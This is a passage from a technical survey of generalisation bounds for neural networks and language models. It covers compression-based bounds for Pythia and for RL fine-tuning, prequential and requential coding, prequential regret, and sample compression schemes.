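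Azuma's inequality assumes that every loss might vary over the whole range Δ. The new inequality, modelled on one that David Freedman proved in 1975, uses the variation that actually occurs. Its proof resembles the one for the PAC-Bayes bound. For each token, let x be the loss and y the loss that the model itself predicts, which is its average loss if its own probabilities were correct. Let E[x] be the true expected loss given the context, and let v(a) = a − ln(1 + a), which is about a²/2 for small a. For a fixed model and a fixed number t between 0 and 1/Δ:

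1. The quantity exp(t(E[x] − x) − v(t(y − x))) has an average of at most 1, given the earlier tokens.
2. The product of these quantities over all D tokens therefore also has an average of at most 1, so it exceeds 1/ε with probability at most ε.
3. Taking logarithms limits the average of E[x] − x to ln(1/ε)/(tD) plus the average of v(t(y − x))/t.
4. A union bound over the models in the code and over a grid K of values for t allows the user to choose both after seeing the data.

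All the terms can be computed from the training text, because y depends only on the model. The resulting theorem concerns a version of the model with rounded weights and smoothed predictions. With losses in nats, its expected loss over the training contexts is at most

R̂ + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (R̂_q − R̂), where C = (N/D) b ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ)/D.

The terms are as follows:

- R̂ is the training loss of the original model.
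- C is the description length in nats per training token. Its second part is negligible for a large corpus.
- C ln V is the description length multiplied by the loss from random guessing.
- Σ√C is the cost of variation in the losses. Σ is at most twice the root-mean-square difference between the actual losses and the ones the model predicts.
- √(2C) is the cost of smoothing. The proof sets α to about C/(1 + C).
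- R̂_q − R̂ is the quantisation gap, the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights.

With one weight per 20 tokens and 4 bits per weight, the description takes 0.2 bits per token, so C is about 0.14 nats. Multiplying C by ln V, which is 10.8 for a vocabulary of V = 50,000, gives a main term of 1.5 nats per token. For comparison, random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats, and the training loss is around 2. Azuma's inequality would give a term of at least √(C/2) ln V, or 2.8 nats. The relative advantage over Azuma grows as C falls, because the main term is proportional to C and the Azuma term to √C.

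Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia's developers published the training text and many intermediate versions of each model. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so Finzi and colleagues evaluated each one at the point where it had been trained on about 20 tokens per weight. They had to interpolate between saved versions of the two smallest models, because these reached that point very early in training. They rounded the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard method that adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors.

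Finzi and colleagues excluded the 12-billion-weight model because it "failed to quantize properly". It was the only model taken from the end of its training run, and they suggest that the lower learning rate at that point may be responsible. The measured trends therefore stop at 6.9 billion weights. The table gives the size of each term at 4 bits per weight. The values for loss variation come from the curve they fitted to their measurements, Σ = 0.27 + 8,337 × N^(−0.54).

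| Term | Nats per token | As the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| Description length, C ln V | 1.5 | constant |
| Smoothing, √(2C) | 0.5 | constant |
| Loss variation, Σ√C | 0.3 at 70 million weights, 0.1 at 6.9 billion | falls |
| Quantisation gap | a fraction of a nat | falls |

The bound on the generalisation gap falls with scale, as the paper's title states, but about 2 nats of it stay constant. Most of the improvement in the guaranteed loss comes from lower training loss. For the larger models, the guaranteed loss is a little over 4 nats per token, which is equivalent to choosing among about 70 equally likely tokens, whereas a loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7. The bound is far from tight, because the observed gap is very small in models that see each token only once or a few times.

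A lower limit requires fewer bits per weight. Other researchers, using better rounding methods than GPTQ, have found that larger models tolerate coarser rounding. Finzi and colleagues relate this to the curvature of the loss. If the loss is sensitive to changes in only a few directions in weight space, the harm from rounding can decrease as the number of weights grows. They measured a suitable pattern of curvature in Pythia but have no explanation for it, and the rounding method in their argument takes too much computation to run. *Requential Coding* (2026) instead derives the description length from the training run, which lowers the limit on the gap to 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million weights.

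The theorem still applies only to training contexts. Finzi and colleagues add that the loss on natural text may matter less than the quality of the text a model generates, which none of these bounds cover.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

After this first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train language models further for particular uses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes answers to a set of problems, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves a compression bound for this setting. Each problem counts as one independent example, so this bound, unlike the token-level bounds, covers new problems from the same distribution.

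The new difficulty is that the model draws its answers at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. The Gumbel-max trick separates the randomness from the model. To draw a token, we generate a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, calculate −ln(−ln u), and add this noise to the logarithm of the token's probability. We then output the token with the largest sum. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, this procedure outputs the first with probability exactly 0.7. We can generate all the noise before choosing a model, and the answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the weights.

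With m problems, n answers to each, and rewards of 0 or 1, the bound states that the expected accuracy on new problems is at least the training accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√n) √((L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

In the first bracket, the 1 accounts for the random choice of problems and the 1/√n accounts for the noise. With 64 answers per problem, 1/√n is 1/8, so the noise increases the penalty by an eighth.

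The description covers only the changes to the pretrained weights, and Zhu and colleagues keep these very short. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. Train a teacher by reinforcement learning. The teacher is the pretrained model plus a LoRA update with millions of trainable numbers.
2. Train a student to imitate the teacher. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal for each token. The student is the same pretrained model with a tiny adapter, which has 16 trainable numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total. Fixed random matrices and the pretrained weights determine how these numbers change the model.
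3. Round the 3,984 numbers to five shared values and encode them.

The bound depends only on the final adapter and its accuracy, so the teacher's size and the search for good training settings do not lengthen the description. Training the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning gave bounds 15% lower on average. A standard LoRA update of the same model was too long to give a non-vacuous bound, even at rank 1.

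Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba with four billion weights, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the pretrained model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

These figures are enough to estimate the length of the adapter's description. Zhu and colleagues measured training accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 problems, which adds 2.2 points to the penalty at 95% confidence. If the largest gap, 11 points, belongs to the 456,285 mathematics problems, the formula above accounts for the remaining points, about 8.8. Solving it for L gives roughly 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, close to the 7,726 bits reported in the paper's appendix. The penalties calculated from the reported lengths also match the range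 of 6 to 11 points.

| Task | Training problems | Adapter length in bits | Calculated penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The programming and general-knowledge adapters are shorter because more than 80% of their numbers take the same value, close to zero.

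Zhu and colleagues suggest using such bounds to certify specialised models before deployment. As with learned priors, a held-out test does this better, because setting aside 4,096 of the problems would give a penalty of about 2 points. The compression bound is more useful for explaining why the training generalises, since it shows that one kilobyte of changes is enough to achieve most of the teacher's accuracy.

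The same approach works for other forms of post-training. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies it to models that evaluate text, and measures description length by rounding the parameters and running a general-purpose file compressor on them.

### Why fine-tuning takes so few bits

One kilobyte could not hold much mathematics, so the student's ability comes mostly from its four billion pretrained weights. These weights are part of the prior and add nothing to the description length, as in the transfer-learning bounds for image classifiers.

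Lotfi and colleagues isolated this effect in their document-level paper by using SubLoRA to train two copies of GPT-2, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random ones. Each copy had 30,000 trainable parameters. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the bound on the error rate was 35% for the pretrained copy and 72% for the randomly initialised one. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the bounds were 39% and 53%. Random guessing has an error rate of 50% on both tasks, so only the copy with the pretrained prior had non-vacuous bounds.

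The prior must be independent of the examples in the bound, so the model can be pretrained on other mathematics problems, even ones from the same distribution, but not on the fine-tuning problems themselves. If a model had memorised the answers to all 456,285 problems during pretraining, an empty adapter would give perfect training accuracy with a description of almost no bits. The formula would then give a lower bound of nearly 100% for accuracy on new problems, although the true accuracy could be far lower.

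Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this overlap. Several of their sources, including the general-knowledge tests MMLU and ARC, had been public for years when Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, so its pretraining text may well contain some of the problems. The bounds are valid only if it contains none of them. A safer test would use problems written after the pretraining data were collected.

### Prompts as descriptions

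A user can also adapt a language model by changing only the prompt, the instruction placed before each input. The prompt then fully describes the change. A language model can supply the prior because it assigns a probability to any string of text, so natural phrases take fewer bits than strange ones. In 2023, Akinwande and colleagues used this idea on image classifiers controlled by prompts and obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error when the training sets were large.

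In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) bounded the error of prompts for recognising hate speech, using only 150 to 300 examples. They searched for prompts that minimise the bound, and made the prior more informative by first giving the language model a sentence about the task. The best prompt, "Is this hate speech?", took 25 bits under this prior. Its error bound was 47% at 90% confidence, and its test error was 11%. A longer prompt, chosen only for its training accuracy, took 120 bits and had a vacuous bound of 163%. Prompts chosen with an informative prior also had slightly lower test errors than the others, but the differences were within the margin of error.

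Madras and colleagues also learned a prior from prompts that had worked in an earlier search. The condition on overlapping examples applies to this prior too.

Short messages can also explain why repeated use of the same validation set need not cause much overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies AI agents that carry out machine learning research and repeatedly check their models against a validation set. If the final model depends on that set only through a message from a list fixed in advance, the description length is at most the logarithm of the number of messages on the list. A message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 1,561 bits. With 50,000 validation examples, the error rate on new data then exceeds the validation error by at most about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, however often the agents consulted the set.

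## Measuring a model's description length through its training run

Rounding a network's weights gives a description with length proportional to the number of weights, even if training has hardly changed them. At 4 bits per weight, a network with a billion weights takes four billion bits to store, however many examples it was trained on. Describing the training run instead avoids this dependence on the number of weights, because the receiver can repeat the training once the data arrive.

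### The prequential code

A prequential code sends data piece by piece and codes each piece with the model trained on the pieces before it. The name, from "predictive" and "sequential", goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. Suppose the sender wants to transmit three yes-or-no labels. Both sides use a simple model that estimates the probability of "yes" as (number of "yes" labels so far + 1) / (number of labels so far + 2). If the labels are yes, yes, yes, the code works as follows:

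1. The untrained model gives "yes" a probability of 1/2, so the first label takes 1 bit.
2. Both sides update their models. The probability of "yes" is now 2/3, so the second label takes log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits.
3. After another update the probability is 3/4, and the third label takes 0.42 bits.

The total is 2 bits instead of 3. The receiver then makes one last update and has the same model as the sender, although the sender never transmitted it. This model gives "yes" a probability of 4/5.

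For a neural network, the code length of each example is the network's log loss on that example just before training on it. The total code length is the area under the loss curve, so a network that learns quickly gives a short code. The sender and receiver must use the same random seed so that their copies of the network stay identical.

Retraining a network after every label would take too long, so Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, sent the labels in blocks to a receiver who already had the images. They coded the first block with a uniform distribution over the classes, and each later block with a network trained on all the blocks before it. The table compares the length of this code with the lengths of other codes for the same labels, in thousands of bits. The figures for stored weights come from networks in earlier papers and leave out the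 bits needed to correct the networks' errors.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 199 | 166 |
| Weights stored at 32 bits each | more than 8,600 | more than 428,000 |
| Weights compressed for small devices | more than 400 | more than 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The variational code is the bits-back code for a network with Gaussian noise in its weights, plus the bits needed to encode the labels, so its length involves much the same trade-off as a PAC-Bayes bound. Training for this code minimises its length directly, yet the prequential code was a fifth as long on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10. The prequential networks were also more accurate, classifying 93% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with less than 70% for the variational networks. Blier and Ollivier could not say whether the optimisation,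 the Gaussian form of the noise or Bayesian coding itself was responsible for the variational code's worse results. In Dziugaite and Roy's random-label run, Gaussian noise was also an inefficient way to describe what the network had stored.

The prequential code is also shorter than the one from the subspace method of Lotfi and colleagues, whose best CIFAR-10 model and its corrections take about 70,000 bits. Its main weakness is the start of the run, when a large network has few examples and predicts badly. On CIFAR-10, the best network used fewer bits per label than uniform guessing after 1,000 images, but its total code length took 5,000 images to match that of uniform guessing. Switching between models during the run reduces the extra bits used at the start.

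### Estimating the model's share of the code

The prequential length covers the data and the model together. For text it is far too long to use in a generalisation bound, because most of it goes on details of the text that no model could predict. To estimate the model's share, researchers subtract the number of bits that the same data would take under the final model:

Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final model's loss on example i).

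On a plot, this is roughly the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Blier and Ollivier suggested this interpretation, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same estimate.

The justification comes from Kolmogorov complexity. Up to a small term, the length of the shortest program for the model equals the length of the shortest program for the data and model together, minus the length of the shortest program for the data given the model. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the two measured lengths are only upper limits on these quantities, so their difference need not be an upper limit on the model's length. For example, if the measured lengths are 100 bits for the data and model together and 60 bits for the data given the model, the difference is 40 bits. But the data might really take only 10 bits given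 the model, in which case the model could take up to 90.

In the three-label example, the final model gives the sequence yes, yes, yes a probability of 0.51, which corresponds to 0.97 bits, so the estimate of the model's share is 2 − 0.97 = 1.03 bits. With two "yes" labels and one "no", the estimate is 0.79 bits. The final model depends only on how many of the three labels are "yes", so there are four possible models, with estimated lengths of 1.03, 0.79, 0.79 and 1.03 bits. The Kraft sum for these lengths is 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no prefix code can describe the four models this briefly.

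Finzi and colleagues used this estimate to study how the information a compute-optimal language model takes in grows with its size. For Pythia models with N weights, the estimate was about 600,000 × N^(0.5 ± 0.1) bits. Scaling laws predict similar growth. If the loss approaches its limit as D^(−β) for D training tokens, the area between the loss curve and the final loss grows as D^(1−β), and a published value of β gives D^0.63. Since compute-optimal training uses a fixed number of tokens per weight, the information per weight should fall as models grow.

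At the sizes measured, though, the estimate was longer than the rounded weights. On the fitted curve, the estimate for the model with 6.9 billion weights is about 7 bits per weight, compared with 4 for its rounded version. The two curves cross at 20 to 30 billion weights, beyond the range of the data. Bounds from the estimate were looser than those from rounding but improved faster with scale. The bounds from the estimate are also not guaranteed to hold, because no actual code has the estimated length.

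### Requential coding

Shikai Qiu and colleagues obtained a valid code in *Requential Coding* by no longer sending the real training data. They train a second model, the student, on text that it generates itself, while a teacher model decides which pieces of that text to use. The teacher is usually a copy of the same network that trains on the real data. Only the sender needs it. The procedure repeats these steps:

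1. Sender and receiver use a shared random seed to generate the same numbered list of candidate batches from the current student.
2. The sender picks a candidate by a random rule that favours text the teacher finds more probable than the student does. The rule makes the chosen batch follow the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the number of the chosen candidate.
4. Both sides train their copies of the student on that batch.

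To see why this saves bits, suppose the student is a fair coin, the teacher is a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and a batch is 1,000 tosses. Prequential coding would use the student's code to send one particular batch from the biased coin, at 1 bit per toss, or 1,000 bits in total. Requential coding can send any batch that looks like the biased coin's output. A fair coin produces such a batch about once in 2^278 tries, so the candidate's number takes about 278 bits. This is 1,000 times the KL divergence of 0.278 bits between the two coins.

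In general, the average message length is at most K + 2 log₂(1 + K) + 5.21 bits, where K is the KL divergence from the teacher to the student for the whole batch. For the coins, this limit is about 300 bits. For batches of more than 100,000 tokens, the logarithmic and constant terms hardly matter, and the student's description length is close to the sum of the KL divergences over the run. When the student and teacher assign the same probabilities, a message takes only a few bits, however unpredictable the text is.

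The choice of teacher affects the code length. The teacher has to be better than the student for the student to learn anything, but every difference between them adds bits. Qiu and colleagues average the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes noise that would otherwise add bits as the student followed it. They also reset the teacher to the student's weights from time to time, then train it on real data until it matches its loss from before the reset. The student's training pauses during this step, so the step adds no bits, and the new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one.

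Sending a model this way is impractical because the sender has to search through about 2^K candidates for each batch. Even the coin example would require searching around 10^84. Smaller batches make the search faster but the code longer. However, a generalisation bound needs only the length of the code, which can be calculated by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The length of an actual message would vary at random, but Qiu and colleagues estimate that for a model with 100 million weights it would stay within about 1% of the calculated value.

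As with other compressed models, the guarantee covers the student, not the teacher, so anyone starting from an existing model has to distil it into a student first. Rounding, by comparison, works on finished weights without another training run.

### What the shorter codes show

Qiu and colleagues first compared the codes on models with 100 million weights, trained on two billion tokens of text or image data. Per token, the requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter than the prequential one, which took more space than the uncompressed 32-bit weights. The requential code was also much shorter than the estimate that subtracts the final loss. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues found that this estimate is typically several times longer than the requential code, although the two rank datasets similarly. They recommend the estimate as a quick, rough measure when the loss curve is already available.

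With 20 training tokens per weight, the requential code takes roughly 1 bit per weight. This cuts the main term in the token-level bound for compute-optimal models from 1.5 nats per token, at 4 bits per weight, to about 0.4. For models of up to a billion weights, Qiu and colleagues obtained bounds that were lower than those from a hypothetical rounding of the weights to 4 bits that does no harm to the model's predictions. The number of bits per weight also fell as a power law with model size once they excluded the smallest models. If this trend continues, the bound on the generalisation gap approaches zero as models grow, which is impossible at a fixed 4 bits per weight.

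The limit of 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million weights cannot be compared directly with the limit of about 2 nats for Pythia. The 0.26 limit is for text split into single characters, with a vocabulary of 96, where random guessing has a loss of only 4.6 nats. Pythia's tokens are mostly longer than one character.

Qiu and colleagues found that larger models had shorter codes at the same loss. The number of bits needed to reach the smallest model's final loss fell as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. Lotfi and colleagues had found that the code for image classifiers grew slowly with width, but suspected that their compression method was the cause. The requential result supports this suspicion, though for a different kind of model. Ensembles that averaged the predictions of up to eight networks also needed shorter codes for a given loss, because a single stream of messages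 trained all the members.

Part of this advantage may come from computation, since a larger student predicts the teacher's text better but the receiver does more work to run it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that using a large model to encode a small model's training data might shorten the small model's code too. The experiment therefore shows that large models can have short descriptions, but it does not show that small models of equal quality have no short descriptions.

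Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the description-length term rose faster, and the bound was lowest after about one pass through the data. They read this as a prediction of gradual overfitting. It is weak evidence for that, because the sender in the requential code adds a message at every step and never removes one, even if the model later forgets what it learned from it. With a fixed amount of data, the bound must therefore eventually rise in any long training run, whether or not the test loss does.

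The code also separates what a model can learn from what is random. For datasets of five billion tokens each, it was short for both random strings and simple repeating ones, longer for images, and longest for text. A prequential code gives similar lengths for random strings, images and text, because it includes their unpredictable details.

### Prequential regret and the generalisation gap

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang and colleagues also use the prequential code for image labels. They subtract the final model's loss on the training labels from the code's length and call the difference the prequential regret. This is the same estimate of the model's share of the code length as before, and they ask whether it predicts the generalisation gap.

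They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, with three depths and various batch sizes, weight penalties and random seeds. Each network used a random subset of 15,000 images, sent in up to 40 blocks of growing size. Among the networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the gap, whether they measured the gap in log loss or in error rate. The best competing measure, which combines estimates of the information in the weights and in the network's internal representations, reached 0.84 for log loss and 0.72 for error rate. An estimate based on the weights alone reached 0.25 and 0.08. On CIFAR-100, the regret's correlation with the gap was also above 0.9 for 99 networks.

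These correlations are partly expected. The network that codes each block has not yet trained on it, so the prequential length is a sum of losses on held-out images. About half of the images are coded by networks already trained on nearly half of the data or more. The regret then subtracts the training loss, as the generalisation gap does.

A related quantity makes the overlap exact. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, also start from the prequential length but subtract the final model's loss on test data, multiplied by the number of training examples. The two definitions differ only in which loss they subtract, so for n training examples

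regret / n = excess description length / n + (test loss − training loss).

The last bracket is the generalisation gap in log loss. The regret therefore contains the gap it is supposed to predict, and the two will correlate strongly whenever the excess description length varies little between networks or rises with the gap. The regret is still useful because calculating it doesn't require a separate test set. But much of its success comes from testing the model on each block before training on it, and any held-out estimate of the loss also uses data the model hasn't trained on.

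The two quantities differ when labels are random. If a network memorises 50,000 random ten-class labels, its final training loss is near zero but the prequential length is at least about 166,000 bits, so the regret is at least about that large. The excess description length is near zero if the network's predictions for new images stay close to uniform, since its test loss and its prequential length are then both about 3.3 bits per image. The excess can be negative if memorising makes the network confidently wrong on new images. Donoway and colleagues prove that it is non-negative on average if no training step raises the expected loss on new data.

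Excess description length is meant to measure what fine-tuning adds to a language model, and especially to distinguish bringing out an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. In experiments from a companion paper, small adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight when the ability was already present, and at more than 1 bit when it was new. Excess description length counts only what helps on new data, whereas regret estimates everything the model has absorbed, including memorised labels, which are the part that matters for a bound on overfitting.

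Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to treat regret as a description length. They prove that the average regret is at least the mutual information between the trained weights and the training labels, given the inputs. The proof assumes that the final model gives the training labels at least as high a probability as anyone could infer from the weights, the inputs and how the training algorithm behaves. The three-label example violates this assumption, because someone who knows that the final model gives "yes" a probability of 4/5 can be certain that all three labels were "yes", but the model gives that sequence a probability of only 0.51. Networks may violate it too, since changing one training label will often change the final weights at least slightly, and the weights then identify the labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails under strong memorisation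 and that they can't check it directly for deep networks.

### Bounds that allow a code to use the inputs

The Occam bound requires a code that is fixed before the training data are drawn. The prequential code for image labels doesn't meet this requirement, because the receiver needs the training images to decode it. *PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003) proves a bound for codes that depend on the inputs in this way. The bound applies to m + n examples split at random into m for training and n for testing. The receiver has all the inputs but no labels, and doesn't know which examples are in which group. A string of L bits must then determine a prediction for every input.

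For example, a classifier that outputs "yes" above some threshold can label 100,000 different numbers in only 100,001 ways, so 17 bits are enough to describe its predictions on all of them, even if the threshold has infinitely many digits. This is how the VC dimension fits into the scheme. According to Langford's page *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, PAC-Bayes, Occam and sample compression bounds also fit into it.

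The proof uses the random division into two groups. Suppose a string's predictions are wrong on a + b of the m + n examples. The chance that b or more of these errors fall into the test group is

Bucket(m, n, a, b) = Σ C(n, t) · C(m, a + b − t) / C(m + n, a + b), summed over t from b to a + b.

A union bound over all strings shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model with *a* training errors has at most b_max test errors, where b_max is the largest b for which the chance is at least δ · 2^(−L). With 50,000 examples in each group, an 8,000-bit string, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the test error rate is at most about 15%.

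Yang and colleagues combine this theorem with their result on regret. Their code for the weights depends on which inputs the network trained on, so the string must also identify the training group. There are C(m + n, m) possible groups. For 15,000 training and 10,000 test images, identifying one takes about 24,000 bits, or 1.6 bits per training image. Yang and colleagues present two theorems of this kind as generalisation guarantees, but a short calculation shows that these extra bits make both vacuous.

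Their first theorem is for training without randomness. It limits the number of test errors to the largest b for which Bucket(m, n, a, b) is at least

(δ/2) · 2^(−2E[R]/δ) / C(m + n, m),

where E[R] is the expected regret. Now let b = n, so that every test prediction is wrong. Only one term of the sum remains, and it simplifies to

Bucket(m, n, a, n) = C(a + n, n) / C(m + n, n).

The numerator is at least 1, and C(m + n, n) equals C(m + n, m), so this chance is at least 1/C(m + n, m). The threshold is below this bound for every regret, including zero. The largest permitted b is therefore always n, and the theorem implies only that a network makes at most n errors on n test examples.

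A case with two training and two test examples, where there are six ways to choose the training group, shows the reason. If a model is wrong on exactly two of the four examples, the chance that both fall into the test group is 1/6. To rule this out, the threshold would have to be above 1/6. But specifying the training group in the code divides δ/2 by 6, which leaves a threshold of at most about 0.004 at δ = 0.05. The same happens at any size, because even the most extreme split of the errors is at least as likely as the particular training group that the code has to specify.

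The second theorem allows random training. It limits the two-coin divergence kl between the error rate on the training group and the error rate on all m + n examples to

(1/m) · [ln C(m + n, m) + 2E[R]/δ + ln(2ξ/δ)],

where ξ is a constant of at least 1 from an earlier PAC-Bayes theorem. The left-hand side has a maximum because the training examples are part of the whole set. It is largest when one group is entirely right and the other entirely wrong, and its value is then ln(1 + n/m). On the right, C(m + n, m) is at least ((m + n)/m)^m, so the first term alone is already at least ln(1 + n/m). The other two terms are not negative, so the inequality holds for all possible error rates and excludes none of them. With equally large groups, for instance, the left-hand side never exceeds 0.69, while the first term on the right is close to 1.39 for large m.

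The case for prequential regret as a predictor of generalisation therefore rests on the measured correlation, part of which follows from how regret is defined. Conditional mutual information handles the random split better because it counts only the information the trained model reveals about the split, not all the bits needed to specify it.

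## Sample compression: models determined by a few training examples

When a model depends on only a few of its training examples, those examples can serve as its description. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth used this idea in 1986 to prove a generalisation bound. Their sample compression schemes consist of two maps the user fixes before seeing any data. The selection map picks k of the n training examples, and the reconstruction map turns those k into a model. In the basic version, the model must be right on all n training examples.

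Classifiers that label numbers "yes" above some threshold have a sample compression scheme of size one. The selection map keeps the smallest training example labelled "yes", and the reconstruction map returns the classifier that labels that number and everything above it "yes". An algorithm that puts the threshold halfway between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" needs to keep both examples. A single training example can specify a threshold with infinitely many random digits, even though no finite codeword can describe it.

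A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Those nearest examples, the support vectors, determine the boundary. Running the SVM algorithm on the support vectors alone gives the same classifier, so the algorithm can serve as the reconstruction map, as Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations*. If a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, d + 1 examples are enough to determine the SVM's boundary in d dimensions.

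### The unused examples as a test set

The bound for zero training error follows from treating the n − k unselected examples as a test set:

1. Fix k positions in the training set, such as the first 50. The reconstruction map builds a model from the examples in these positions without using the others, so the other n − k examples are fresh for this model.
2. As in the Occam bound for zero training error, a model with a population risk above ε gets all n − k fresh examples right with probability at most e^(−ε(n−k)).
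3. The selection map chooses the positions after looking at all the data, so the bound has to hold for every possible choice. There are C(n, k) of them, and the union bound limits the total failure probability to C(n, k) · e^(−ε(n−k)).
4. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ (ln C(n, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k).

With 10,000 training examples, k = 50 of them selected, and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 311.9 + 3.0, and the error is at most about 3.2%. If the user doesn't know k in advance, they have to split δ across all possible values of k, which adds less than 0.1 percentage points here.

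Without the choice of positions, the limit would be only 0.03%. Nearly all of the bound therefore comes from ln C(n, k), the information needed to specify which examples the selection map picked. This term is 450 bits here, or nine bits per selected example. In general it is at most k(1 + ln(n/k)), so the bound shrinks like (k/n) ln(n/k) instead of k/n, which is the source of the log n factor.

The selection map may also output a message of b bits, which adds b ln 2 to the numerator. Ordinary description-length bounds correspond to schemes that keep no examples and put everything into the message (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*).

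If the model makes some errors on the unselected examples, a square root replaces the ratio, as in the Occam bound. For the same n, k and δ, a version that Bazinet and colleagues use limits the gap between the population risk and the error rate on the unselected examples to about 13 percentage points.

### Stable schemes

Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* that the logarithm cannot be removed for some schemes. Suppose the right answer is always "no". Before seeing any data, we assign to each possible input x a random set of other inputs that makes up 0.07% of the distribution. The reconstruction map turns x into a classifier that wrongly answers "yes" on this set. The selection map picks a training example whose set contains no training examples, if there is one. With 10,000 training examples, each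 has about a 0.09% chance of qualifying, so about nine qualify on average, and at least one almost always does. The resulting classifier has no training errors, but its risk of 0.07% is seven times k/n, which is 0.01% here because the scheme keeps one example. This multiple can grow in proportion to ln n as the training set gets larger.

This scheme finds a classifier that is right on the training set by luck. If we delete an unselected example, the selection map may switch to a different training example that now qualifies. A scheme is stable if, whenever the selection map picks a set T from a training set, it also picks T from any subset of that training set that contains T. The threshold and SVM schemes are stable. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) traces the property to a 2020 paper by Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues. Hanneke and Kontorovich followed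 it with further applications in 2021.

Stability reduces the number of cases in the union bound. Divide the 10,000 examples into 100 blocks of 100. The 50 selected examples lie in at most 50 of the blocks. Because the scheme is stable, it would return the same model if it received only those 50 blocks, so the 5,000 examples in the other blocks serve as a test set. The union bound now covers the ways to choose 50 blocks out of 100, not the far more numerous ways to choose 50 examples out of 10,000. This lowers the limit on the error from 3.2% to 1.4%. In general, dividing the data into 2k equal blocks gives

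R ≤ 2(k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

which has no log n.

The average risk has a simpler bound. To derive it, we draw n + 1 examples and leave one out at random before training. If a stable scheme would not have selected that example from the full set, leaving it out doesn't change the model, and the model classifies it correctly. An error is possible only if the left-out example is one of the k selected, so the average risk is at most k/(n + 1). For SVMs this is (d + 1)/(n + 1). Haghifam and colleagues obtain 2(d + 1)/n by bounding the SVM's conditional mutual information.

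The sharpest high-probability bound for stable schemes comes from a 2023 paper by Campi and Garatti. It limits the probability that a fresh example would change the selection. This probability is at least as large as the risk, since a scheme that must fit every example can't keep its selection after an error. The limit is the value of ε that solves

C(n, k)(1 − ε)^(n−k) / Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε)^(m−k) = δ/n, summed over m from k to n − 1.

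In the running example it is 0.74%, not far above k/n, which is 0.5%.

Paccagnan and Tirlea give a short proof. If a fresh example would change a selection with probability above ε, each additional training example leaves it unchanged with probability below 1 − ε, so the selection is unlikely to remain the same after thousands of examples. They also show that no better bound can be proved from stability alone. Their construction draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, goes through them in increasing order, and keeps each one until a number exceeds a threshold set just above the bound for the current selection size. The bound then fails with a probability that can be made arbitrarily close to δ.

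### Schemes for every learnable class

A class of classifiers with small compression schemes is easy to learn. Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether, conversely, every class of finite VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. Early schemes used boosting, which combines many weak classifiers in a vote, but their size grew as d log n, where n is the number of training examples. Moran and Yehudayoff removed the dependence on n in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015), which proves that a size of 2^O(d) is always enough.

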